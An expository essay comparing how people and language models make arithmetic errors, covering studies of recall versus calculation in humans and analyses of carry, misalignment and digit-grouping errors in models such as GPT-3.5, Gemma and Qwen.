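When people get a multiplication problem wrong, they are more likely to give a number that was the right answer to a recent problem. This is difficult to explain by faulty adding. A student who adds sixes and loses count has no reason to stop at 42 more often because 42 was the right answer half a minute ago, but a student who searches memory for the answer could be more likely to recall 42 for that reason.

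Campbell and Clark had expected priming to be strongest on the next problem and then fade. Instead, in three of the four conditions, students were less likely than chance to repeat the answer they had just given, and in the fourth they were no more likely than chance to do so. Campbell and Clark concluded that people briefly suppress an answer after using it, while its activation lasts longer. They proposed this suppression to explain the result, so the experiment does not test it.

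### How a calculation becomes a memory

Children begin by calculating, before they have a network of facts to recall, and their early mistakes may shape what they remember later. Robert Siegler built a computer simulation of this process. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, he assumes that a child associates each problem with several answers, some of them wrong. For 5 + 3, these might be 6, 7, 8 and 9.

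The associations can have two shapes. In a *peaked* distribution, nearly all the strength belongs to one answer. In a *flat* one, several answers share it. The simulation solves a problem in these steps:

1. It chooses a strategy, such as recall or counting. Strategies that have been fast and accurate, both on this problem and in general, are more likely to be chosen.
2. If it chooses recall, it draws one of the associated answers at random, with stronger answers more likely. If 3 has 80% of the total strength for 2 + 1, it draws 3 on 80% of attempts.
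3. If the strength of that answer exceeds a threshold, called the confidence criterion, it gives the answer. Otherwise it returns to the first step.
4. If it chooses another strategy, it carries that strategy out and gives the result.
5. Whatever answer it gives becomes more strongly associated with the problem.

A peaked distribution therefore leads to recall, because the strongest answer usually comes up and passes the threshold. With a flat distribution, the answers that come up are often too weak, so the child is more likely to use a *backup strategy*, which for multiplication is usually repeated addition.

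Repeated addition goes wrong in two main ways. A child working out 8 × 4 may add seven or nine fours instead of eight and get 28 or 36, which are operand errors. Or the child may add eight fours but make a small mistake and get 33, which is a close miss. These two classes together account for 86.4% of the adult errors in the table.

According to Siegler, children also make these errors most often when they recall answers, and so do adults under time pressure. The last step of the simulation suggests why. A child who gets 36 for 8 × 4 strengthens the link between that problem and 36, and may later remember 36 without adding. A calculation error can therefore become a recall error with the same wrong answer, so the answer alone does not show which one a child has just made.

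The simulation can recover from a bad start. It got 8 × 9 wrong on 8 of its first 10 attempts, but by the end of learning it was right 99% of the time. Its wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, and 72 came up more often than any other answer, so the link to 72 became the strongest. By the same reasoning, a child who always made the same mistake would strengthen the link to the wrong answer instead.

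Siegler supports the link between calculation and memory with data from third- and fourth-graders. The problems they often added incorrectly were also the ones for which they often recalled a wrong answer. The simulation predicts this, but we would also expect it if large numbers made both adding and remembering harder.

### A network that can only look answers up

Christianson and Becker showed that a system with no ability to add can produce close misses. A close miss such as 29 is therefore not proof of calculation, even though no one learns 29 as a product.

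One idea is that people represent numbers in two ways, as rough quantities and as exact symbols. A stroke patient known as DRC seemed to have kept the first and lost the second. DRC could quickly estimate the answer to an arithmetic problem, but had to count to find it exactly.

Christianson and Becker's network has three stages. It first receives each digit as a rough quantity. Large digits overlap more than small ones, so 8 and 9 are harder to distinguish than 2 and 3, and random noise makes confusion possible. The network then converts each quantity into an exact digit. Next, it looks up the product in a part with 32 internal units, one for each problem it had to learn. Christianson and Becker chose that number to make this part behave like a stored table. The product comes out as rough quantities, which the network converts into the digits of the answer.

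After a medium amount of training, the network got 85 of 320 problems wrong. The table compares its errors with those of adults.

| Class of error | Adults | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Operand | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Close miss | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Non-table | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Table | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Operation | 3.0% | 0% |

The network answered 64 to 7 × 8 on half of its attempts, an operand error, and 44 to 6 × 8 on three out of ten attempts, a close miss. It did no adding to get either answer, so close misses are weaker evidence of calculation than they seem.

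The columns match partly because Christianson and Becker picked the amount of training that fitted people best. But the proportions were similar with less or more training. As the error rate fell from 36% to 20%, operand errors stayed between 61% and 66% of the total. Girelli and colleagues had found that the proportions also vary little between adults. Both results suggest that the kinds of error depend more on how a system stores the multiplication table than on how well it has learned it.

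People sometimes make operation errors, such as answering 11 to 4 × 7. The network never did, because it had learned only multiplication and had no sums to confuse with products. Christianson and Becker suggest that memory for sums may interfere with memory for products, but leave open the possibility that the two kinds of mistake arise at different stages. A person who misreads the sign, for instance, could add correctly and still make an operation error.

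An earlier network by Anderson and colleagues also stored the multiplication table, but it made too many operand errors and no table, non-table or operation errors. This pattern counts against it as a model of people, however many problems it gets right. Christianson and Becker's later network fits better, but that does not establish that people work the same way. They say they do not understand which features of their design produce the proportions of errors, and *Memory for Multiplication Facts* describes a differently built network that also reproduces adults' errors and response times.

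### Evidence from response times

Since recall and calculation can produce the same wrong answers, psychologists also measure how long people take. The most reliable finding is the *problem-size effect*, which is that people are slower and make more errors on problems with larger numbers. Zimmerman and colleagues fitted a line to the times in their phone game. The line gives an average of 2.6 seconds for 2 × 3 and 4.4 seconds for 7 × 8, including the time to type the answer. The corresponding error rates are about 3% and 13%.

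Either calculation or recall could produce this effect. Adding eights seven times takes longer than adding threes twice, but people also meet small problems more often and may remember them better. Christianson and Becker's network showed the effect in its errors without calculating anything. In *Effects of problem size, operation, and working-memory span on simple-arithmetic strategies*, Imbo and Vandierendonck (2008) list three sources of the effect: on large problems, people recall less often, recall more slowly and calculate more slowly. All three contributed in their study of 60 Flemish children.

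The exceptions are more informative than the general trend. Problems that multiply a number by itself, known as *ties*, are unusually fast. In the phone game, the line for ties gives 2.7 seconds for 7 × 7, much less than for 7 × 8. Adding sevens would take about as many steps for either problem, so the gap suggests recall. Problems with a 5 are also about a third of a second faster than their size predicts, but this is weaker evidence of recall because counting in fives is easy.

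Most of the players spoke Spanish, in which four of the products rhyme, as in "seis por cuatro es veinticuatro" (6 × 4 = 24). For three of the four, people were significantly faster when they saw the numbers in the rhyming order, which would make sense if they remembered the table as phrases. However, the answer to each of these problems also ends in the second number, and Zimmerman and colleagues could not rule out that this made people faster instead. They also found that people were generally faster with the larger number first, and suggest that 8 × 3 may be easier to think of as 8 + 8 + 8. So the same players may have used both recall and calculation.

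Researchers can observe the change from calculation to recall by inventing an operation whose answers nobody has memorised. Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, taught people to solve problems such as 4 # 17 in three steps. They subtracted the first number from the second to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added that to the second number to get 31. By about the 60th time they saw a problem, they remembered the answer instead of calculating it.

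Practice usually speeds people up along a power law, a smooth curve in which each round saves less time than the last. Rickard found that this curve fitted calculation times and recall times separately, but not the two combined. People seemed to be switching from calculation to recall as well as getting faster at calculating. Their learning was also highly specific to the problems they had practised, whereas just getting faster at the three steps should have made them faster on new problems too.

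### Asking people how they did it

Rickard's curves require many repetitions of the same problem. A simpler way to distinguish recall from calculation is to ask people after each answer which they used. Imbo and Vandierendonck counted an answer as recalled if a child said it had "just popped into their head", and as calculated if the child described counting or working from a known fact, such as 9 × 4 = 40 − 4.

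Siegler used response times to check children's reports of how they had added. When children said they had counted up from the larger number, the size of the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variation in response times across problems, as expected if each counting step takes about the same time. When they reported any other method, it accounted for less than 40%. He warns that averaging over methods can hide the variety of methods children use.

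These reports are sometimes wrong. In another study, some children told Siegler and Eric Jenkins that they had counted from one, although they had audibly started from the larger number. People may also report recalling an answer that they calculated too fast to notice.

Brain recordings have not yet solved this problem. Brunner, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders*, measured electrical brain activity in 31 children and found different rhythms for answers the children said they had remembered and those they said they had worked out. But the study kept only small problems for the remembered answers and only large problems for the worked-out ones, so some of the difference could come from the difficulty of the problems rather than the method the children used.

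### Do adults recall small sums or count very fast?

Recall is hardest to tell from calculation in sums such as 3 + 2. Adults get about 99% of them right, so there are hardly any errors to analyse, and the argument depends almost entirely on small differences in how long people take to answer.

Silent counting takes about 125 milliseconds per step. Adults' times for small sums rise much more slowly than that as the numbers grow. According to Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), early researchers concluded that adults normally remember the answer and count for only about 5% of problems, which would explain the slow rise in average times. Later theories explain the rise by interference and by how often people meet each sum.

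Catherine Thevenot and Pierre Barrouillet propose that counting becomes fast and unconscious with practice. On their account, a person adding 3 + 2 runs quickly along a mental sequence of numbers, at perhaps a few tens of milliseconds per step. This works only when both numbers are 4 or less, because people can hold only about four items in the focus of attention. For larger numbers, people must remember the answer or use a slower method. The theory therefore predicts that people will take longer to answer as the sum rises when both numbers are at most 4, and that this pattern will change beyond that point.

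In 2018 Chen and Campbell reviewed the evidence and concluded that it "does not justify revision of the long-standing assumption" that recall is the most efficient method. They attribute the rise in response times for very small sums to interference in memory. They also question whether anything changes at 4. They argue that problems that sum to 10 are unusually easy to remember, so including them makes the times for larger problems look flat when they are rising.

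Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that the change is visible in the data that Chen and Campbell discuss. When people added 1 to another number, their times rose by 28 milliseconds per step for the very small problems, but by only 7 for the larger ones. Thevenot and Barrouillet say that among the other problems, times stayed flat for sums from 7 to 10, even when sums of 10 were excluded. Chen and Campbell also exclude sums of 9, reasoning that these may benefit from being close to 10. Thevenot and Barrouillet object that sums of 11 should then benefit too, but do not.

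A larger study partly supports both sides. In *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023), Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues, including Thevenot, tested 128 people aged 8 and over. When they removed sums to 10 and ties, and included problems with a 1, the flat stretch disappeared. Adults who spoke their answers aloud slowed by 59 milliseconds per step on problems with numbers up to 4, and by 67 milliseconds on problems with a larger number. This supports the objection that the choice of problems created much of the apparent change.

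The brain scans from the same study support fast counting. In the 8- and 9-year-olds, about half of whom still count, activity in three brain regions rose with the sum. In older participants it still rose for problems with numbers up to 4, but not reliably for larger problems. If people had replaced counting with recall, different regions should have taken over. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study may have missed a rise for larger problems. When Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues compared small and larger problems directly in adults, the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three regions.

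More recent evidence from children points towards recall. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, tested 61 first- and sixth-graders. Ties such as 3 + 3 took longer as the numbers grew in first grade but not in sixth, as one would expect if the children had come to remember them. Other sums still took longer as they grew, both among the very small ones and among somewhat larger ones, whereas fast counting would predict a difference between these two groups of sums.

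People may count to solve some sums and recall the answers to others. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023), in *The development of simple addition problem solving in children*, conclude that whether children count automatically or recall the answer depends on their skill and the size of the problem. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a simulation that uses whichever method is predicted to be faster, and that counts faster with practice. The researchers tested it on data from adults who spent three weeks learning to add numbers to letters, as in E + 5 = J.

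Adults who practised an unfamiliar alphabet task for three weeks memorised larger problems before smaller ones, and the simulation did the same. This makes sense if people memorise an answer mainly when counting would take too long. If small problems were easier to remember, we would expect people to memorise those first. Counting and recall were both still in use at the end, so the two methods can coexist during learning. The result does not show that they still coexist after decades of use, because three weeks is far less practice than an adult has had with 3 + 2.

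## What do addition and multiplication errors reveal about language models?

Adults get small sums wrong so rarely that psychologists have to measure how long they take to answer. Language models fail at long sums much more often, and researchers can give them thousands of problems, so the wrong answers provide most of the evidence.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model often failed to carry a 1. This suggested to OpenAI's researchers that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table". Brown and Burton had reasoned similarly about children, since a missed carry makes sense only if someone is adding columns. But the paper doesn't give a count of these errors, and a count matters because a missed carry leaves a digit one too low, as will about one in nine random wrong digits.

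Another group drew the opposite conclusion a year later in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021). GPT-3 correctly answered 99,999,999 to 12,345,678 + 87,654,321, but gave the same answer to 12,345,678 + 8,765,432. The correct answer is 21,111,110. The researchers guessed that GPT-3 remembered the first sum from the internet and could not calculate. However, a system that lined up the two numbers on the left instead of the right would add 12,345,678 and 87,654,320 and get 99,999,998, one less than GPT-3's answer. We can't tell from this one error whether GPT-3 remembered the first sum or misaligned the numbers.

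### Errors caused by how digits are grouped

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found a much more regular error in GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3. GPT-3.5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, whereas a person would write 8,302,080. Typing the commas changes the grouping, because a comma is always a separate token. Singh and Strouse gave the model 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, each after eight solved examples. It got 75.6% right without commas and 97.8% with them.

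Most of the extra errors came from sums whose answer has more digits than either number being added, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. On 400 such sums written without commas, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time. Two of its wrong answers had the wrong length or were not valid numbers. In all the others, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong.

The fourth digit of the answer starts a group that draws on two different pairs of groups in the question. The groups in the question are 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and those in the answer are 118, 315, 36. The group 118 is the start of 830 + 352 = 1182. The next group, 315, begins with the last digit of that sum, raised from 2 to 3 by a carry, but its other two digits come from 208 + 945. When the answer is no longer than the longest number in the question, its groups line up with that number's groups. Singh and Strouse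 suspect that the misalignment in longer answers causes the errors.

Missed carries would not produce this pattern. They would leave the fourth digit one too low, but GPT-3.5's wrong digits were off by many different amounts, and errors of one were only slightly more common. Where the lengths did match, sums with many carries were no harder for it than sums with few. Matching the question to similar sums in the training data wouldn't explain why the fourth digit was wrong every time either. Singh and Strouse therefore conclude that some systematic process is at work, though the errors do not show what it is.

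Singh and Strouse also ruled out two other reasons why commas might help. One was that the model is more familiar with numbers written that way, but grouping the digits from the right with #, $ or a space worked about as well. The other was that commas add tokens, which could give the model more steps in which to calculate, but separators that grouped the digits from the left added just as many tokens and didn't help. These experiments are stronger evidence than the error pattern alone, because Singh and Strouse changed the suspected cause and the errors largely disappeared. GPT-3.5 also did nearly as well when they had it rewrite the sum with commas before answering. The effect was weaker in GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presume is a smaller model.

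Even with commas, GPT-3.5 still got 25 of 1,300 sums wrong. In 24 of these, a digit was off by one, and it was always the last digit of a group, which depends on a carry from the next group.

### Answers that are close in digits but not in value

Someone who estimates 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 might say 831 or 834 instead of 833. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, report that language models are more likely to say 823 or 633. They asked Llama 3 to solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last one.

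Llama 3 writes each of these totals as a single token, so the format cannot explain why it is more likely to output 823 than 834. The difference must come from how the model computes the answer.

Levy and Geva also asked Llama 3 which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. It chose wrongly for 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model compared numbers by rough size, it should make far fewer errors on pairs like 121 and 821 than on pairs like 121 and 122. They conclude that the model represents each digit separately, and they support this with evidence from its internal activity.

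The errors are strong evidence against a mechanism that adds whole quantities with a little noise, which would mostly produce near misses such as 834. They are weaker evidence about what goes wrong with the digits. In the example above, the units add up to 23, so the model should carry 2. Carrying 1 instead would give 823. An answer of 633 would have to come from a different mistake, such as misreading a digit in the hundreds.

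### A rule that uses only the next column

A model that writes one digit at a time has to choose the first digit before it has written down any carries. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models choose that digit with a heuristic that takes only the next column into account. They got the idea from the models' internal activity, then tested it against the models' errors.

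The rule works for 147 + 293. The hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 13. A 1 carries into the hundreds whatever the units digits are, so the rule correctly gives 4 as the first digit of the answer, 440.

In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so they carry into the hundreds only if the units carry a 1 into the tens. The rule ignores the units, so its choice between 3 and 4 for the hundreds digit is a guess.

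More generally, suppose the digits in the next column add up to *t*, and the largest possible carry into that column is *c*. The rule calculates *t*/10 and (*t* + *c*)/10 and rounds both down. If the results agree, it carries that amount; otherwise, it picks one at random. In the addition of two numbers, *c* is 1, so the results differ only when *t* is 9.

To test this, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 problems that cover every way a carry can affect the first digit. The table shows how often the rule and three models get that digit right.

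| Set | Example | Rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Units carry, tens do not | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Units carry makes the tens carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50% | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens carry by themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens make 9, nothing carries | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50% | 71% | 75% | 80% |

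The models failed mainly on sums where the rule gives only a guess, which is good evidence against two simpler explanations. If the models tended to forget carries, they would often get the first digit wrong in sums like 252 + 163, but they almost never did. If each carry made a sum harder, 256 + 142 would be one of the easiest because it has no carries, but the models had trouble with it.

However, the models do better than the rule on both hard sets, and a tendency to carry when the carry is uncertain cannot explain this. A model that ignores the units cannot tell the two hard sets apart. If it carries in 70% of these problems, it will get 70% right in the set where carrying is correct and 30% right in the other. The two scores should add up to about 100% however often it carries. Mistral's add up to 148%, Gemma-2-2B's to 143% and Gemma-2-9B's to 174%, so all three models must use the units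 to some extent. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B scored 94% on the set where carrying is correct because it tends to carry when the carry is uncertain, but that tendency would have lowered its score on the other set, where it still got 80%.

### How accurate should the rule be?

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4% of the time. Two digits can add up to any total from 0 to 18, and the rule gives only a guess for one of these 19 totals. They count that guess as half right and divide 18.5 by 19.

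This treats all 19 totals as equally common, but they aren't. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, while only one adds up to 0. With random digits, the rule requires a guess on 10% of problems and should be right 95% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues give the 97.4% figure in both their February 2025 preprint and their revised version.

The difference matters because they treat the prediction as an upper limit on models' accuracy. Without a solved example to copy, Mistral got the first digit right 94.0% of the time and Gemma-2-2B 92.2%, both below the limit. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, above both 95% and 97.4%. Like its results on the two hard sets, this suggests that the larger model uses more than the next column.

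The same correction applies to longer lists of numbers. When four numbers are added, the units can carry up to 3. If the tens digits add up to 28, the carry into the hundreds may be 2 or 3, and the rule doesn't determine which. With random digits, this happens in 20% of sums of three numbers and 30% of sums of four. A guess would be right half the time, so the rule's accuracy should fall to 90% and then 85%. Baeumel and colleagues give 92.8% and 87.8%. They found that models' accuracy fell roughly as the rule predicts, but was lower than predicted with eight or more numbers. They suspect that few such sums appear in the models' training data.

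Llama 3, which writes three digits at a time, was also tested on six-digit numbers. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds digits add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the tens, so a model following the rule has to guess the thousands digit. The largest version of Llama 3 got that digit right on 48% of such sums, compared with 67% when the hundreds carried by themselves and 79% when nothing carried. This fits the rule, but a model that usually leaves out doubtful carries would show the same drop. The test had no set of sums in which the hundreds digits added up to 9 and no carry arrived from the tens, which could have separated the two explanations.

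One mistake can also lead to others. After wrongly starting the answer to 246 + 155 with a 3, models tended to write 391 instead of 301, which kept the answer close to the correct 401. After wrongly starting 256 + 142 with a 4, they tended to write 400, close to the correct 398. Counting every wrong digit separately would record two or three errors where the model made one wrong choice about a carry.

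### Misalignment and close carry errors in commercial models

Mistral-7B and the Gemma-2 models are small. Bie and colleagues looked for similar errors in large commercial models by asking them to add much longer numbers. They gave each model 100 random sums for each number length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that could not run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most were already making mistakes at 20 digits.

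Two classes of error account for most of the failures. In a *misalignment error*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted left or right. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match the result of a shift of up to ten places in either direction. They don't require later digits to match because models often make further mistakes there. A random answer would meet this test about 0.002% of the time. By this definition, GPT-3's answer of 99,999,999 in 2021 was a misalignment error.

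A *close carry error* is a mistake about a borderline carry. Bie and colleagues identify one by checking the first wrong digit from the left, then adding up the column to its right, including any carry into that column. The mistake is a close carry error if the digit is one too high and the column adds up to 9, or if the digit is one too low and the column adds up to 10. For example, any answer in the thirties is a close carry error for 10 + 19 = 29, as is any answer in the twenties for 11 + 19 = 30.

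| Model | Errors that fit either class |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

These shares are far above chance. If the first wrong digit were random, it would be one too high about a ninth of the time and one too low just as often. The next column would have the required total in roughly one in ten of those cases, so only about 2% of errors would count as close carry errors.

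The totals in the table combine models that made different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. A close carry error usually leaves most of the digits correct, but misalignment can make nearly all of them wrong. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50% too long and sometimes had thousands of digits.

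Close carry errors also change how we should interpret GPT-3's missed carries. A pupil who knows the school method but sometimes forgets to carry should forget just as often when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10. The commercial models' missed carries were concentrated in columns that added up to 10, and the models also wrongly carried when a column added up to only 9. This looks more like misjudging whether a quantity has reached 10 than forgetting a step. Some of these models can reason before they answer, so the errors may come from more than one way of adding.

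### A pattern that repeats every three digits

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. For example, it did better with 60-digit numbers than their length would suggest. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, as GPT-3.5 did, so a 60-digit number divides evenly, while a 61-digit number leaves one digit over. Bie and colleagues found the same pattern in the misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to group digits in threes. They did not find it in the Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit at a time.

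The size of the misalignment also fits this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 usually misaligned the numbers by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. In each case, that is the length of one token.

But grouping can't be the whole cause, because the models that read one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may make numbers easier to align because there are fewer tokens to match up, though leftover digits may reduce that advantage.

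### Does each borderline carry fail independently?

Close carry errors might come from a bug that makes a model get certain borderline carries wrong every time, or they might be random slips. Bie and colleagues tested a simple version of the random-slip explanation, in which a model has the same probability *p* of failing at each borderline carry, independently of the others. If a sum has *n* borderline carries, the model gets them all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 2% and 15 borderline carries, this is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%.

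For each model, the researchers chose *p* to match its accuracy on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. Because this choice guarantees that the formula matches the accuracy, the test is whether it also predicts where the first mistake falls. The formula gives a probability of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ that a model gets *i* borderline carries right and then fails at the next one. The predictions were often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline carry.

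This is evidence against models losing track, because they would then fail more often later in the answer. It doesn't show that the same model would answer the same sum differently on another attempt. The digits might determine exactly which carries fail, and with random numbers those failures would still be spread evenly through the answers, so the formula would fit just as well.

### The noisy carry model

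Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain why some carries fail more often than others. They propose that a model estimates the amount arriving from the right as a continuous quantity, then rounds it down to get the carry. They call this quantity the *carry potential*, written Φ:

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1,000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ is the sum of the digits in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Adding everything to the right of the hundreds, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and dividing by 100 gives the same result. Rounding 1.51 down gives the correct carry of 1.

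In this account, the model's estimate of Φ contains some random noise. An estimate of 1.45 or 1.6 still rounds down to 1, so this sum is safe. If the true value were 1.01, though, a small error could bring the estimate below 1, and the model would carry nothing. The predicted carry is

⌊Φ + ε⌋

where ε is noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and the brackets mean rounding down. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of an error is

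*Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that normally distributed noise exceeds *z* standard deviations. The first term is the risk of carrying too little and the second is the risk of carrying too much.

Wen and colleagues tested this with 10,000 sums of three long numbers on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads one digit at a time. They stopped each answer at the first wrong digit, so one error could not cause others. Mistakes were common when Φ was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. With σ at about 0.05, the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors.

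In one of their examples, the correct answer is 1,315,288,899,060, but Qwen3-4B answered 1,315,289,000,060. The numbers to the right of the millions add up to 899,060, so Φ for the millions digit is about 0.9 and nothing should carry. The model carried 1, an error that the formula predicts about 2% of the time. It then wrote 000 where the correct answer has 899, which kept its answer close to the true total, much like answering 400 for 256 + 142.

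The same pattern of errors appeared when Qwen3-4B added more numbers, but σ rose from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. The formula does not predict this rise. Wen and colleagues fitted σ again for each quantity of numbers, so the theory describes where errors occur better than it explains how many there are. They suggest the noise comes partly from the model having to spread its attention over more digits.

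### Which account of carrying fits better?

The lookahead rule and the noisy carry model both predict mistakes on sums such as 246 + 155. Under the lookahead rule, the language model works out the carry using only the exact digits in the next column, while under the noisy carry model it uses an imprecise estimate based on all the columns to the right. The two accounts therefore make different predictions for other sums. The table shows how often each predicts a wrong first digit, assuming σ = 0.05.

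| Problem | Tens digits add up to | Φ | Lookahead rule | Noisy carry model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 1.01 | 50% | 42% |
| 140 + 261 = 401 | 10 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |
| 251 + 140 = 391 | 9 | 0.91 | 50% | 4% |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | 1.15 | 0% | 0.1% |

The two sums that make 401 are a good test of the two accounts because they have the same answer and the same carry potential, but only one requires the model to use the units digits to get the first digit right. A wrong first digit in either sum would count as a close carry error, so Bie and colleagues' totals can't be used to decide between the accounts.

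The five sets of problems from Baeumel and colleagues allow a rough test of the noisy carry model. If the digits in each set are random and σ is 0.05, it predicts that language models will get the first digit right on about 68% of sums where a carry from the units makes the tens carry, and on about 76% of sums where the tens digits add up to 9 and nothing carries. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%, whereas the lookahead rule predicts 50% for both. On the three easy sets, the noisy carry model predicts 97% to 100%, and Gemma-2-2B scored 96% to 99%.

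This close agreement is probably partly luck, because the noise level comes from a different model adding three much longer numbers. The noisy carry model also doesn't explain all the results. It predicts lower scores when a carry from the units makes the tens carry than when the tens digits add up to 9 and nothing carries. Mistral and Gemma-2-9B showed the opposite, so they seem to be biased towards carrying as well as noisy.

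The results on sums where the tens carry by themselves are slight evidence against the noisy carry model. In random problems of this kind, the tens digits add up to exactly 10 about a fifth of the time, as in 140 + 261, and the noisy carry model predicts mistakes on some of these sums. At the same noise level, it predicts about nine mistakes in 300 problems, but the three language models made only one between them. With less noise, it would predict fewer.

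The models did so well on both hard sets that a strict limit of one column looks unlikely. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also report in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* that different parts of a model handle carries of different lengths. But a model could use the next column accurately and the columns beyond it only roughly, which would combine the two accounts. Testing many pairs like the two sums that make 401 would show how much of the error pattern each account explains.

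### Why multiplication errors look different

Long multiplication ends with an addition, so borderline carries might cause mistakes there too. Bolton and colleagues tested this by fitting the noisy carry model to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers. The carry model fit worse than predicting the average error rate for every problem. On the usual scale, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than the average, it scored −1.74, compared with 0.80 for addition.

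One reason may be that the carries are much larger. When three numbers are added, the carry potential is less than 3, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17, because the tens column holds 81 + 81 plus 8 carried from the units, which makes 170. The model also has to compute the partial products before adding them, so an error in the answer may come from that earlier step. Carries still made a difference, since products that need none, such as 40 × 22, were easier than products such as 99 × 55.

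Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits were usually odd when the correct digit was odd and even when it was even. Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% matched the correct digit in this way, compared with 44.4% expected by chance, since only four of the nine possible wrong digits match. For example, 34 × 27 is 918, and a wrong answer such as 938 or 978 keeps the tens digit odd. Getting the carry into the tens wrong by one would instead give 908 or 928, making the tens digit even.

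At most 7.3% of these errors can therefore come from a carry that was wrong by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. The parity of the tens digit depends on the remainder when the product is divided by 20, so the model needs more than the parity of the whole product, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

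The units digit provides much weaker evidence than the tens digit. When the model got the units digit wrong, its answer still matched the correct digit in being odd or even 89.8% of the time, but the chance level was 79.1%. Chance matches are this common because three quarters of products are even and the model writes even last digits especially often.

The pattern is different at the left end of the answer, where 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, as we would expect from mistakes in carrying. These figures come only from the longest products, so they rest on fewer errors. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the correct product by only 1.1% on average.

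Other models also get the overall size right. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral confidently gave 2 as the first digit of 592 × 392, which is 232,064. Rounding to 600 × 400, which is 240,000, is enough to get that digit. The later digits are harder because they require the exact product. A model could therefore estimate the left end of an answer and use remainders for the right end.

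Not every model shows the odd-or-even pattern. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model trained for mathematics, 67.9% of wrong tens digits matched the correct digit in being odd or even. The figure was 45.2% in Llama 3.2 and 44.0% in Gemma 4, about what chance would produce. Bolton and colleagues considered whether Llama lacks the pattern because it reads several digits at once. They put spaces between the digits so that it read them one at a time, but the pattern still did not appear.

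Llama and Gemma got only 25.0% and 28.8% of the products right, which may be why they didn't show the pattern. But low accuracy does not have to hide it. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits in those products still matched. The Qwen models may instead have learned to multiply in a different way.

We also do not know how far the findings on addition apply to newer commercial models. Bie and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025, while Wen and colleagues and Bolton and colleagues used small open models in 2026. None tested a leading commercial model released in 2026. Close carry errors may still be common in those models, or better training may have removed them.

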